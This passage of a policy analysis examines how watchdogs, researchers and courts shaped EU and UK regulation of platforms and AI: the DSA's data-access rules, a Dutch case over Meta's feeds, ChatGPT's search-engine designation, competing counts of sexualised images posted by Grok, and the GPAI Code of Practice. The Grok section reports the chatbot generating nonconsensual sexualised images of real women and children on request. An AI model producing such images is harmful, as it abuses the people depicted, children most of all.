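The decision may also help future reviewers. X had argued that research must be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission rejected this, so a researcher may, for example, study election interference worldwide to understand how it could affect Europe. Marsh and Seiling welcome this reading, though they are not neutral. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog that had tried and failed to get data from X.

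Researchers could still lose these gains. In February 2026, X, Elon Musk and xAI Holdings each appealed to the EU's General Court, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026) summarises X's arguments, including that the Commission interpreted the data-access duty too broadly. If the court agrees, other platforms could also become more restrictive about data access.

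### A feed setting in the Dutch courts

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, obtained a court order against Meta without waiting for the Commission. The DSA gives users of very large platforms the right to a feed not based on profiling. Facebook and Instagram offered one, but switched people back to the personalised feed when they closed the app. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in April 2025 Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to the regulator in Ireland, where Meta has its EU base. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam.

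On 2 October 2025 the district court gave Meta two weeks to make Dutch users' choices permanent and the option easier to find. If it failed, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said the work would take six to twelve months. An appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, ten weeks after the Dutch election that had made the case especially urgent.

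In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, so the daily penalties could run for 100 days instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million. The judges also rejected its complaint that users would not understand the small arrow that opens the feed menu in Instagram's iPhone app. By then, Meta was no longer using the appeal to contest the finding that it had breached the DSA, but it planned to contest that finding in full proceedings.

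In May, Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law. Fabbri warns that Meta may restore the old design if it wins. The order covers only the Netherlands, and Meta argues that the Commission and European regulators, rather than national courts, should decide the issue.

This is a clearer case of influence than the X fine, because the outside group brought the case and the court ordered most of what it asked for. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to be able to sue companies like this. SB 53 does not give watchdogs in California that power.

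But Bits of Freedom was enforcing fairly precise duties. A judge can easily establish whether an app keeps a user's setting after it is closed, but would find it much harder to decide whether TikTok had adequately assessed its effects on teenagers' mental health. Private lawsuits will therefore probably do more to enforce the DSA's specific design rules than its broad duties on systemic risk.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

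Until 2026, the DSA's risk rules covered generative AI mainly when a large platform built it into its service, as X did with Grok. On 31 August that year, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot in that category. OpenAI reported that an average of 159.1 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search function each month between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. That is about three and a half times the DSA's threshold of 45 million.

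Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It qualifies as a search engine because one way it can respond to users' prompts is by searching the web. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027".

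OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for audits, keep a public archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40 to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could request data from OpenAI for a similar study. The right to collect public data may be less useful, because ChatGPT gives most of its answers in private conversations. If OpenAI follows the first platforms' timetable, it will not publish its first risk assessment until 2028.

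It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The user figure counts only people who use its search function, but ChatGPT answers many questions without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, which suggests that OpenAI could try to limit its assessment to search. But Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one. If someone talks to ChatGPT about self-harm and the model replies without searching the web, a narrow reading might leave that conversation out of the assessment.

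Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible but notes that legislators designed the DSA for services that distribute other people's content, whereas a chatbot also produces its own. He suggests that the AI Act could address risks from the underlying model, and the DSA could address the service as people use it.

In a 2023 paper, Vermeulen and Lemoine of AWO, a Brussels consultancy, proposed ways to designate ChatGPT under the DSA. They argued, among other things, that ChatGPT would meet the DSA's definition of a search engine once it could search the web. The Commission's reasoning in 2026 was similar, so their paper may have influenced it.

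The similarity is weak evidence, however, because the argument follows closely from the DSA's definition. Other scholars made the same case, including in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and OpenAI's transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA's general rules since 2024. User numbers also explain the timing more simply. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that its search function had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission then confirmed it was considering a designation. Its notice of the decision refers to user numbers and mentions no academic work. Mast noted two days later that the Commission had not published the decision itself, which would be the best place to look for a citation.

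## Tests that count harmful outputs: the Grok images

Reviewers of a platform's risk reports depend on what the company chose to write down. Around the turn of 2026, outside groups assessed X, Elon Musk's social network, more directly by collecting the images that its built-in chatbot, Grok, was posting publicly and counting how many were sexual.

Musk's AI company xAI makes Grok and owns X. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok's account to alter photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traces the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14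 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

### Three counts

The New York Times estimated that Grok produced 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. On the same day, 22 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, published a separate estimate of about three million in 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* wrongly credited the 1.8 million figure to both organisations.

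AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates platforms' algorithms, had published the first large count on 5 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reported the share of sexualised images in a sample but did not estimate a total for all of X.

| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Dates of those images | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
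| Classifier | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One AI model to find women, another to find sexual content | OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini |
| Human check | 100 images, plus those of apparent minors | A selection | All images of children |
| What counted | People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
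| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January as the end of CCDH's period, but the Times gives 8 January, which fits a period of 11 full days starting on 29 December.

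AI Forensics' figures contain an inconsistency too small to matter. In Bouchaud's summary, 53% of all images showed people in minimal attire. In the body of the report, 94% of images showed a person and 55% of those showed minimal attire, which works out to about 52% of all images.

### From a sample to three million

CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample of 20,000, or just under 65%. Its published total of 3,002,712 implies that it multiplied this share by about 4,621,000 images. Each image in the sample therefore stands for about 231 on X.

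Random sampling adds some uncertainty. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 20,000, the margin is about 0.66 percentage points, or 31,000 images either way. If sampling were the only source of error, the true total would very probably lie between 2.97 million and 3.03 million.

The estimate for children is much rougher because CCDH found only 101 such images in the sample. Multiplying that by 231 gives CCDH's total of about 23,300, but a margin of about 4,500 either way makes anything from 19,000 to 28,000 plausible. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This wording treats the middle of the range as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition of abuse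 material, which a picture of a child in swimwear may not.

Classifier mistakes could distort the total more than sampling error. According to Red Hot Cyber, GPT-4.1-mini scored 95% on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged images that are sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that the model flags). If precision and recall were both 95%, the errors would cancel out and the total would be right. But a model with 91% precision and just over 99% recall would also score 95%, and the true total would then be about 2.75 million. If those two figures were reversed, it would be about 3.28 million. The range between these totals is nearly nine times as wide as the range from sampling.

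The Times multiplied 41% by 4.4 million. Sampling error is negligible with 525,000 images, provided they were typical. But the newspaper analysed images from seven days and applied the result to nine, including 8 January, when X began to restrict the tool.

### Why the estimates differ

CCDH's total is 1.2 million higher than the Times's. CCDH covered a longer period and so had a larger base, but that explains only about 140,000 of the difference. The rest comes from the gap between 65% and 41%.

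The gap exists partly because the Times counted only women. In AI Forensics' sample, 81% of the images of people in minimal attire were of women. If the same was true of CCDH's sexualised images, counting only women would lower CCDH's share from 65% to about 53%. The remaining 12 points probably reflect how strictly each group judged, since the Times called its estimate conservative. AI Forensics' data support the lower figure for women, who appeared in minimal attire in about 43% of all images in its sample, close to the Times's 41%. However, most of AI Forensics' sample period fell before the surge.

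The choice of sample can change the result much more than this. *Grok'd*, by CIR, a nonprofit that investigates online abuse, examined 1,625 requests for abusive images. Of the requests about women, 98% were sexualised, but this percentage cannot be compared with the others because CIR started with abusive requests. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported an estimate by the AI-detection company Copyleaks of about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. CCDH's total works out at about 190 a minute, but Copyleaks counted only images it judged nonconsensual in the stream it observed.

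### What a count can prove

All three counts are large. Even the Times's lower figure far exceeds the 43,000 deepfake videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted at its peak in 2023.

The tests also show that Grok produced sexualised images of children, although the number is uncertain. Some of Grok's images showed children under five. Bouchaud checked by hand the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger, which would have meant telling teenagers from young adults by eye. Thirty of them showed girls or very young women in minimal attire. At that rate, CCDH's 4.6 million images would include about 6,900 such images, less than a third of CCDH's own estimate. The two groups used different definitions and dates, so neither figure disproves the other.

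A count of images provides much less evidence about consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would have met CCDH's definition of sexualised, although he obviously didn't object to it.

AI Forensics came closer because it also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person summoning Grok had not written the original post. In one thread, a teenager had posted a picture of herself with an innocent request, and other users then asked Grok to put her in a bikini and in an explicit sexual pose, which it did. Users made the requests in plain language and did not have to trick the system, which makes it harder for the company to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

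All three groups could see only what Grok posted publicly on X. Users generated more than 5.5 billion images in 30 days, according to a post from Grok's account reported in The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. If that figure is right, CCDH's 4.6 million public images were less than a thousandth of a month's output. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes a separate review of 2,000 user conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics sent examples that seemed to involve minors to French regulators and to an organisation recognised under the DSA as a trusted reporter of illegal content.

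None of the counts could show what managers at X and xAI knew, or why they released the tool without stronger limits. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports under the DSA, and in one of them it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. An investigator would need internal documents or testimony to prove that motive.

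### X's defence

X mainly defended itself by blaming users. In early January, Musk said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that X's safety account took the same position. A post from Grok's account also acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's output is weak evidence of what its managers believed.

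This defence works better for an ordinary platform than for X. The DSA generally protects a platform from liability for what users post if it promptly removes illegal content after learning of it, but here the company's own system made the images. X's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also applies whether or not a user broke the law.

X could also cite the restrictions it introduced. On 8 January it limited image generation by Grok's X account to paying users, and about a week later it said it would stop the account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. The company said it had "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation". AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

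That drop helps X show that it responded, but it also suggests that effective limits had been available all along. Some of the drop may reflect the change in who could use the tool, because verified users made only 22% of images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. The limits were also incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate app and website continued to produce sexual content. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January. Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

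A more general objection, on grounds of free expression, is that a regulator that treated all three million images in CCDH's estimate as abuse would include some lawful expression. Adults may lawfully make and share sexual images with consent, and altered photographs of politicians have a long history in satire. AI Forensics found public figures in 6% of Grok's images, about a third of them political figures. A rule based on consent answers much of this objection, which does not apply to sexual images of children. But a filter cannot determine whether the person in a photograph has consented, so a developer that fears a large fine will probably block some lawful images too.

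### The Commission's case and Ofcom's

Several regulators opened investigations over Grok's images, among them the European Commission and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation after two lawmakers raise the matter |
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its count |
| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 |
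| 12 January | Ofcom opens its investigation |
| 22 January | The Times and CCDH publish their estimates |
| 26 January | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |

The preservation order, which extended an earlier one, matters because it covers the kind of evidence outsiders could not collect. It will soon expire unless the Commission renews it.

In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to physical and mental well-being. The duties to assess and reduce such risks are in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, though the announcement does not give article numbers. The Commission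 is also examining whether X should have sent it a separate risk report on Grok before launch.

X might argue that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle, who studied the corporate and technical links between the two, argues that Grok is either part of X's service or one of its "related systems", and that X should have assessed it either way. OpenAI may face a similar dispute over how much of ChatGPT its search-engine designation covers. Grok's own website and app are harder for the Commission to act against because, according to AI Forensics, the DSA does not currently cover them. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December, when Vergnolle's article appeared.

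Ofcom is enforcing a different law, the Online Safety Act 2023. It contacted X about a week before opening its case and gave the company until 9 January to explain itself, according to Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reported that Ofcom called X's new restrictions a "welcome development" but kept investigating, and that other regulators, including the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, had also opened investigations.

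Ofcom then did its own testing. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) records that Ofcom planned an audit for February and March, using accounts and devices under its control. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the public reports were a fire alarm and Ofcom responded with a police patrol. On 3 February, Ofcom had determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so its case concerns only X.

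Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. After X fixed it, Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content and made no findings on them. It is now focusing on illegal content, including intimate-image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, the step before a final decision, but promised another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

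### The EU ban on nudification systems

After the Grok images, legislators also added a new ban to the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, put into service or use in the EU an AI system that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament and the package's rapporteur, takes credit for the ban. "I made sure this issue was brought into the AI Act Omnibus," he said in Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The Commission had published its Omnibus proposal in November 2025, before the surge on X.

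The ban covers less than the researchers counted. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as covering realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A picture altered to show a clothed woman in a bikini may fall outside that description, yet bikini pictures were among the most common requests to Grok. AI Forensics had warned in January that laws limited to "sexually explicit" material would miss much of the harm. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, could clarify its limits.

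In another respect, the ban is broader than its nickname suggests. McNamara spoke of systems "designed to" create such images, which describes a nudification app better than a general chatbot. But *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must also have adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, to prevent people from making the material, and that requirement could apply to Grok.

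The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* explains that national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. People can also complain to an authority or go to court themselves. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to enforce it without waiting for complaints. The press release from Grüne (2026), the Green party in Austria, added that three member states, including Austria, still lacked the basis for enforcement.

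On the first day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported the next day that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce the DSA against X. However, the DSA case is about whether a very large platform managed its risks, whereas the ban also covers small providers and systems outside any platform.

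### Did the counts make a difference?

The Times and CCDH estimates could not have prompted the Commission's preservation order or Ofcom's investigation, because they were published after both. AI Forensics published before both, but French authorities were already investigating by then. The Commission opened proceedings four days after the two larger estimates appeared. That is very little time to prepare a formal case, and the earlier preservation order suggests that the Commission had already started work.

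Neither the Commission nor Ofcom cited a count when it announced its case. Ofcom referred to "widespread reports", which may have included AI Forensics' work, and the Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised". The Commission's questions match AI Forensics' recommendation that it investigate whether X had adequately assessed Grok, but they also follow from the DSA itself, so the match is little evidence that the recommendation influenced the Commission. Both regulators could easily have learned of the images directly, since the images were public and victims were complaining about them on X.

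The counts could have had more influence on the ban, which legislators adopted later, but the public evidence does not show that they shaped its text. McNamara's statement and the Commission's announcement do not mention any of the counts, and AI Forensics did not recommend a ban in January. It asked the AI Office to investigate xAI's commitments under the Code of Practice and to develop standard requirements for moderating what AI systems produce. The requirement for technical safeguards resembles the second request in theme but not in any distinctive detail. The counts may still have helped politicians argue that the problem was large and urgent.

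### The Internet Watch Foundation

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has a better claim to have influenced the law by counting images. It finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. Its analysts can view and assess such images under an arrangement with police and prosecutors, while most other researchers would risk committing a crime by doing so.

In October 2023 the IWF reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-made images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. They applied the legal test to each image they examined, whereas CCDH scaled up from a sample. A prosecutor or legislator could therefore use the IWF's result without translating "sexualised" into a legal category. The IWF found another 3,512 images on the forum in a 2024 follow-up.

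The UK government cited that later figure in February 2025, when it announced plans to make it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. That citation is stronger evidence of influence than exists for any of the Grok counts. The IWF's count was probably not the only cause, though, because police and other child-protection groups were pressing the same concern.

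In November 2025 ministers also proposed amending the Crime and Policing Bill so that they could authorise AI developers and child-safety bodies such as the IWF to test whether a model can produce abuse images. Without that permission, a tester who generated one could be committing an offence. The government again cited the IWF, whose reports of AI-made abuse material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year.

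Such tests could find a fault before a model's release and would not depend on the output being public. That matters for Grok because the IWF also found that people had used its standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, and a count of posts on X would miss those images. But the proposal would permit testing without requiring developers to submit their models, so testers might still need a company's cooperation before release.

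## Comments on draft rules: the EU Code of Practice and technical standards

Outside groups can also try to change a rule before it takes effect. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is an unusually good test of whether this works. Its drafters published three drafts, invited comments and explained many of their changes, so anyone can compare what a group asked for with the wording before and after. Much of the dispute was about the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

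### Three drafts and a final text

The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) put the number of participants at close to 1,000, from AI companies, academia and civil society. Two of the three took part, and Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser.

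The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. Participants had two weeks to comment on that draft and 19 days to comment on the third, of 11 March 2025. Deadlines like these favour organisations with specialist staff. The final text came out in July 2025, about two months later than the AI Act had envisaged.

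### Why a voluntary code has legal weight

Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other means, and the Commission must then judge whether those means are adequate. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty (*EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Torraco's *Taming systemic risk* therefore describes the Code as having "quasi-binding force".

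Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors overstate the Code's legal effect when they write that companies following it have a "presumption of compliance". The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could follow all of it and still, at least in principle, breach the Act.

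The Code's wording still matters a great deal, because a signatory that ignores a risk every signatory must assess has plainly departed from the Code, but if the Code lets each company choose which risks to assess, the AI Office has to argue that the company chose wrongly.

### Risks to fundamental rights

The March 2025 draft required every signatory to assess four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A separate appendix listed "other types of risks for potential consideration", among them discrimination, invasion of privacy and threats to democracy. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, discrimination had been on the compulsory list until then.

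A company had to assess one of these other risks if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Critics said that the drafters had made these risks "optional", which was slightly inaccurate. The drafters did use that word, in a sentence that Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors quote, but they were describing risk tiers, the levels of severity that a company defines in advance. The inaccuracy may not have mattered much in practice, because the company itself decided whether a risk met the conditions for assessment.

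The Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT Europe), a digital rights group, published the most detailed objection. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the draft actively discouraged companies from considering rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the working groups, complained that the drafters were moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". In late March, 16 organisations and individuals sent a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*, to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. The signatories included CDT Europe, the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ECNL.

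The dispute was over the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the Act, which calls such a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models but also mentions the models' reach and harm to fundamental rights. The drafters read the capabilities phrase as a condition for every systemic risk. The letter's signatories replied that a model's reach or effects could make a risk systemic, and that the Act explicitly names fundamental rights. They also cited Article 51, under which a model can be classified as having systemic risk if its impact is equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

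On the wording alone, the drafters have the better argument. The definition treats reach as one reason an impact may be significant, not as a substitute for the link to capabilities. Article 51 is about which models the rules cover, not which risks their providers must assess. The critics have a stronger case on the definition's purpose. Recital 110, which explains the definition, mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, and it would be odd for legislators to name those risks if they expected them to fall outside it.

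Some rights risks might qualify even on the drafters' reading. CDT cited research finding that larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If a bias grows as models become more capable, it is at least partly a product of their capabilities. But this finding covers only one kind of bias and is weak evidence about risks to privacy or freedom of expression.

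The drafters' other reason was that existing laws dealt better with some of the risks they had left off the list. They mentioned the AI Act's rules for finished AI systems, data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT went through these laws and found gaps in all of them:

- The AI Act's stricter rules for systems apply only to certain uses. A company can build a product on a model with systemic risk and still fall outside them.
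- Even for high-risk systems, a product maker has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. It may have no way to correct a bias inside a model it bought from someone else.
- Data protection authorities were still working out how the law applied to AI models.
- The DSA's risk rules reach a model only if it is part of a very large platform or search engine.
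- The Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

This reply was convincing in March 2025. The DSA gap has since narrowed for OpenAI because ChatGPT has been designated as a search engine, but most model providers still have no such designation.

In the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, the same four risks remain compulsory and discrimination is still not among them. But signatories must now also list other risks that could be systemic, based on five types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples that companies "will draw upon", including discrimination, privacy and democratic processes.

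Suppose a developer finds that its new model tends to rank job applicants from ethnic minorities lower. Under the March draft, it could have decided early on that the problem had nothing to do with advanced capabilities and considered it no further. Under the final text, it has to consider discrimination as a possible systemic risk, analyse its nature and sources, and decide whether it qualifies. It then has to describe this process in the Model Report that signatories submit to the AI Office for each model. Being specific to high-impact capabilities is now one of three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, so the developer can still drop discrimination if it concludes that older, weaker models discriminate just as much, but it could not drop weapons or cyberattacks on those grounds.

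Critics therefore won a duty to consider risks to fundamental rights and explain the result, but not a duty to treat those risks as systemic. The drafters also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the list of possible sources of risk, which had no such entry in the March draft.

In a statement accompanying the final chapter, the chairs kept to their earlier reading of the law, calling the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the Act's definition. They urged the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", and wrote that they had assumed the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. If the Commission followed that advice strictly, the longer list of rights would have little practical effect.

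### Sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images

In the March draft, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images appeared only as examples of rights risks in the secondary list. The joint letter's signatories asked for both to be added to the main list, and warned that the Code could otherwise turn the protection of children into "discretionary business decisions".

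According to the letter, one of the drafters' arguments was that such risks arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model. This is partly true, since a product's maker can filter requests and block images. But some of the problem begins in training. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues pointed to LAION-5B, a large public dataset in which outside researchers found child abuse material. Those researchers could search the dataset only because it was open. When a company keeps its training data secret, nobody else can look for such images and remove them.

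The letter also answered the argument that the Code should resemble the safety frameworks many companies already used. Its signatories had reviewed the industry frameworks the drafters cited and concluded that only one was designed to address human rights and child abuse material in a meaningful way. Copying companies' rules was a poor way to decide whether a risk they had left out was serious.

The final text names both kinds of image among the examples that signatories must draw on, but not among the four compulsory risks. A company can therefore apply the same test of high-impact capabilities to them. The test is especially unhelpful here because small, cheap nudification apps can already make a person in a photograph appear naked. The developer of an advanced model could reasonably argue under the Code that the risk is not specific to advanced models, though that would not help the person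 in the photograph.

The Grok images appeared less than six months after the Code. AI Forensics then asked the AI Office to look into xAI's commitments under the Code, but its wording gave the office a weaker basis than the letter's signatories had wanted. Legislators have since amended the Act itself to ban AI systems that generate such images.

### Independent evaluation of models

The division over outside evaluation was different, because campaigners were defending a requirement already in the draft and much of the opposition came from industry. The March draft required signatories to obtain risk assessments from independent outside assessors before putting a model on the market, starting in November 2025. CDT wanted to keep this requirement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the safeguards as a whole were "considerably diluted from the first draft" but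 welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

*AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, by the London law firm Slaughter and May, reported that industry bodies called the external assessments burdensome. They also had a legal argument, because recital 114 of the Act mentions internal or independent external testing, which seems to allow either. Others told the drafters that there were too few competent evaluators. The drafters had already responded by including the grace period until November and letting companies turn away evaluators who would not protect trade secrets.

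The drafters kept the duty in the final text but changed its content.

| | March 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders do before release | Risk assessments, including tests of the model | Tests of the model |
| Search expected before a company may go without | A public call of at least two weeks | An early search, for example a public call of 20 business days |
| Access for outside researchers after release | Free credits for non-commercial research, including on versions without certain safeguards | Free access for an adequate number of evaluators, including to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning, where available |
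| How long a company may usually delay publication of findings | 30 days | 30 business days, about six weeks |

An evaluator who only tests a model can measure how well it plans a cyberattack. One who assesses the risk can also judge whether the company's safeguards, staffing and assumptions are good enough. The final text is weaker on this point, but it improves access in one respect by covering the model's written reasoning, which can reveal behaviour that doesn't show in its answers.

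Under the final text, companies can avoid outside tests in two ways. They can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or that they searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Either way, they must justify the exemption in the Model Report. A failed search does not stop the release, but the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The duty applies to putting a model on the market, so OpenAI's disclosure that it finished external testing only after a period of broad internal use, which the AI Safety Index criticised, would not by itself show a breach.

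CDT and the letter's signatories also objected that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen to identify. An assessor who thought the company had overlooked a risk would have no mandate to pursue it. The drafters did not change this for tests before release. After release, outside evaluators can publish any new problems they find, and the company must take what it learns from monitoring into account when it next identifies risks. This could correct an omission, but only once people are using the model.

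### How the demands fared

| Request | Result | Final wording |
|---|---|---|
| Make every signatory assess risks to fundamental rights | Partly adopted | Companies must consider them and report on the process, but may find them not systemic |
| Do the same for child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Partly adopted | The Code names both as examples to consider |
| Put discrimination back on the compulsory list | Rejected | It is an example to consider |
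| Keep independent assessment before release | Partly adopted | Outsiders test the model but need not assess the wider risk |
| Let assessors look for risks the company missed before release | Rejected | Tests follow the risks the company has identified |

The changes on rights came after the objections, and probably because of objections of some kind. On 24 June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* that AI companies had received a new draft with wider risk categories that included fundamental rights and democratic processes. The change therefore came within the three months after the letter.

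The people who had negotiated the AI Act for the Parliament and the member states also objected, in a letter to Virkkunen that MLex reported on 25 March. They could say with some authority what legislators had meant, so the drafters may have found them harder to dismiss than civil society. The civil-society letter cites theirs in support, so the two campaigns were connected and their effects cannot be separated.

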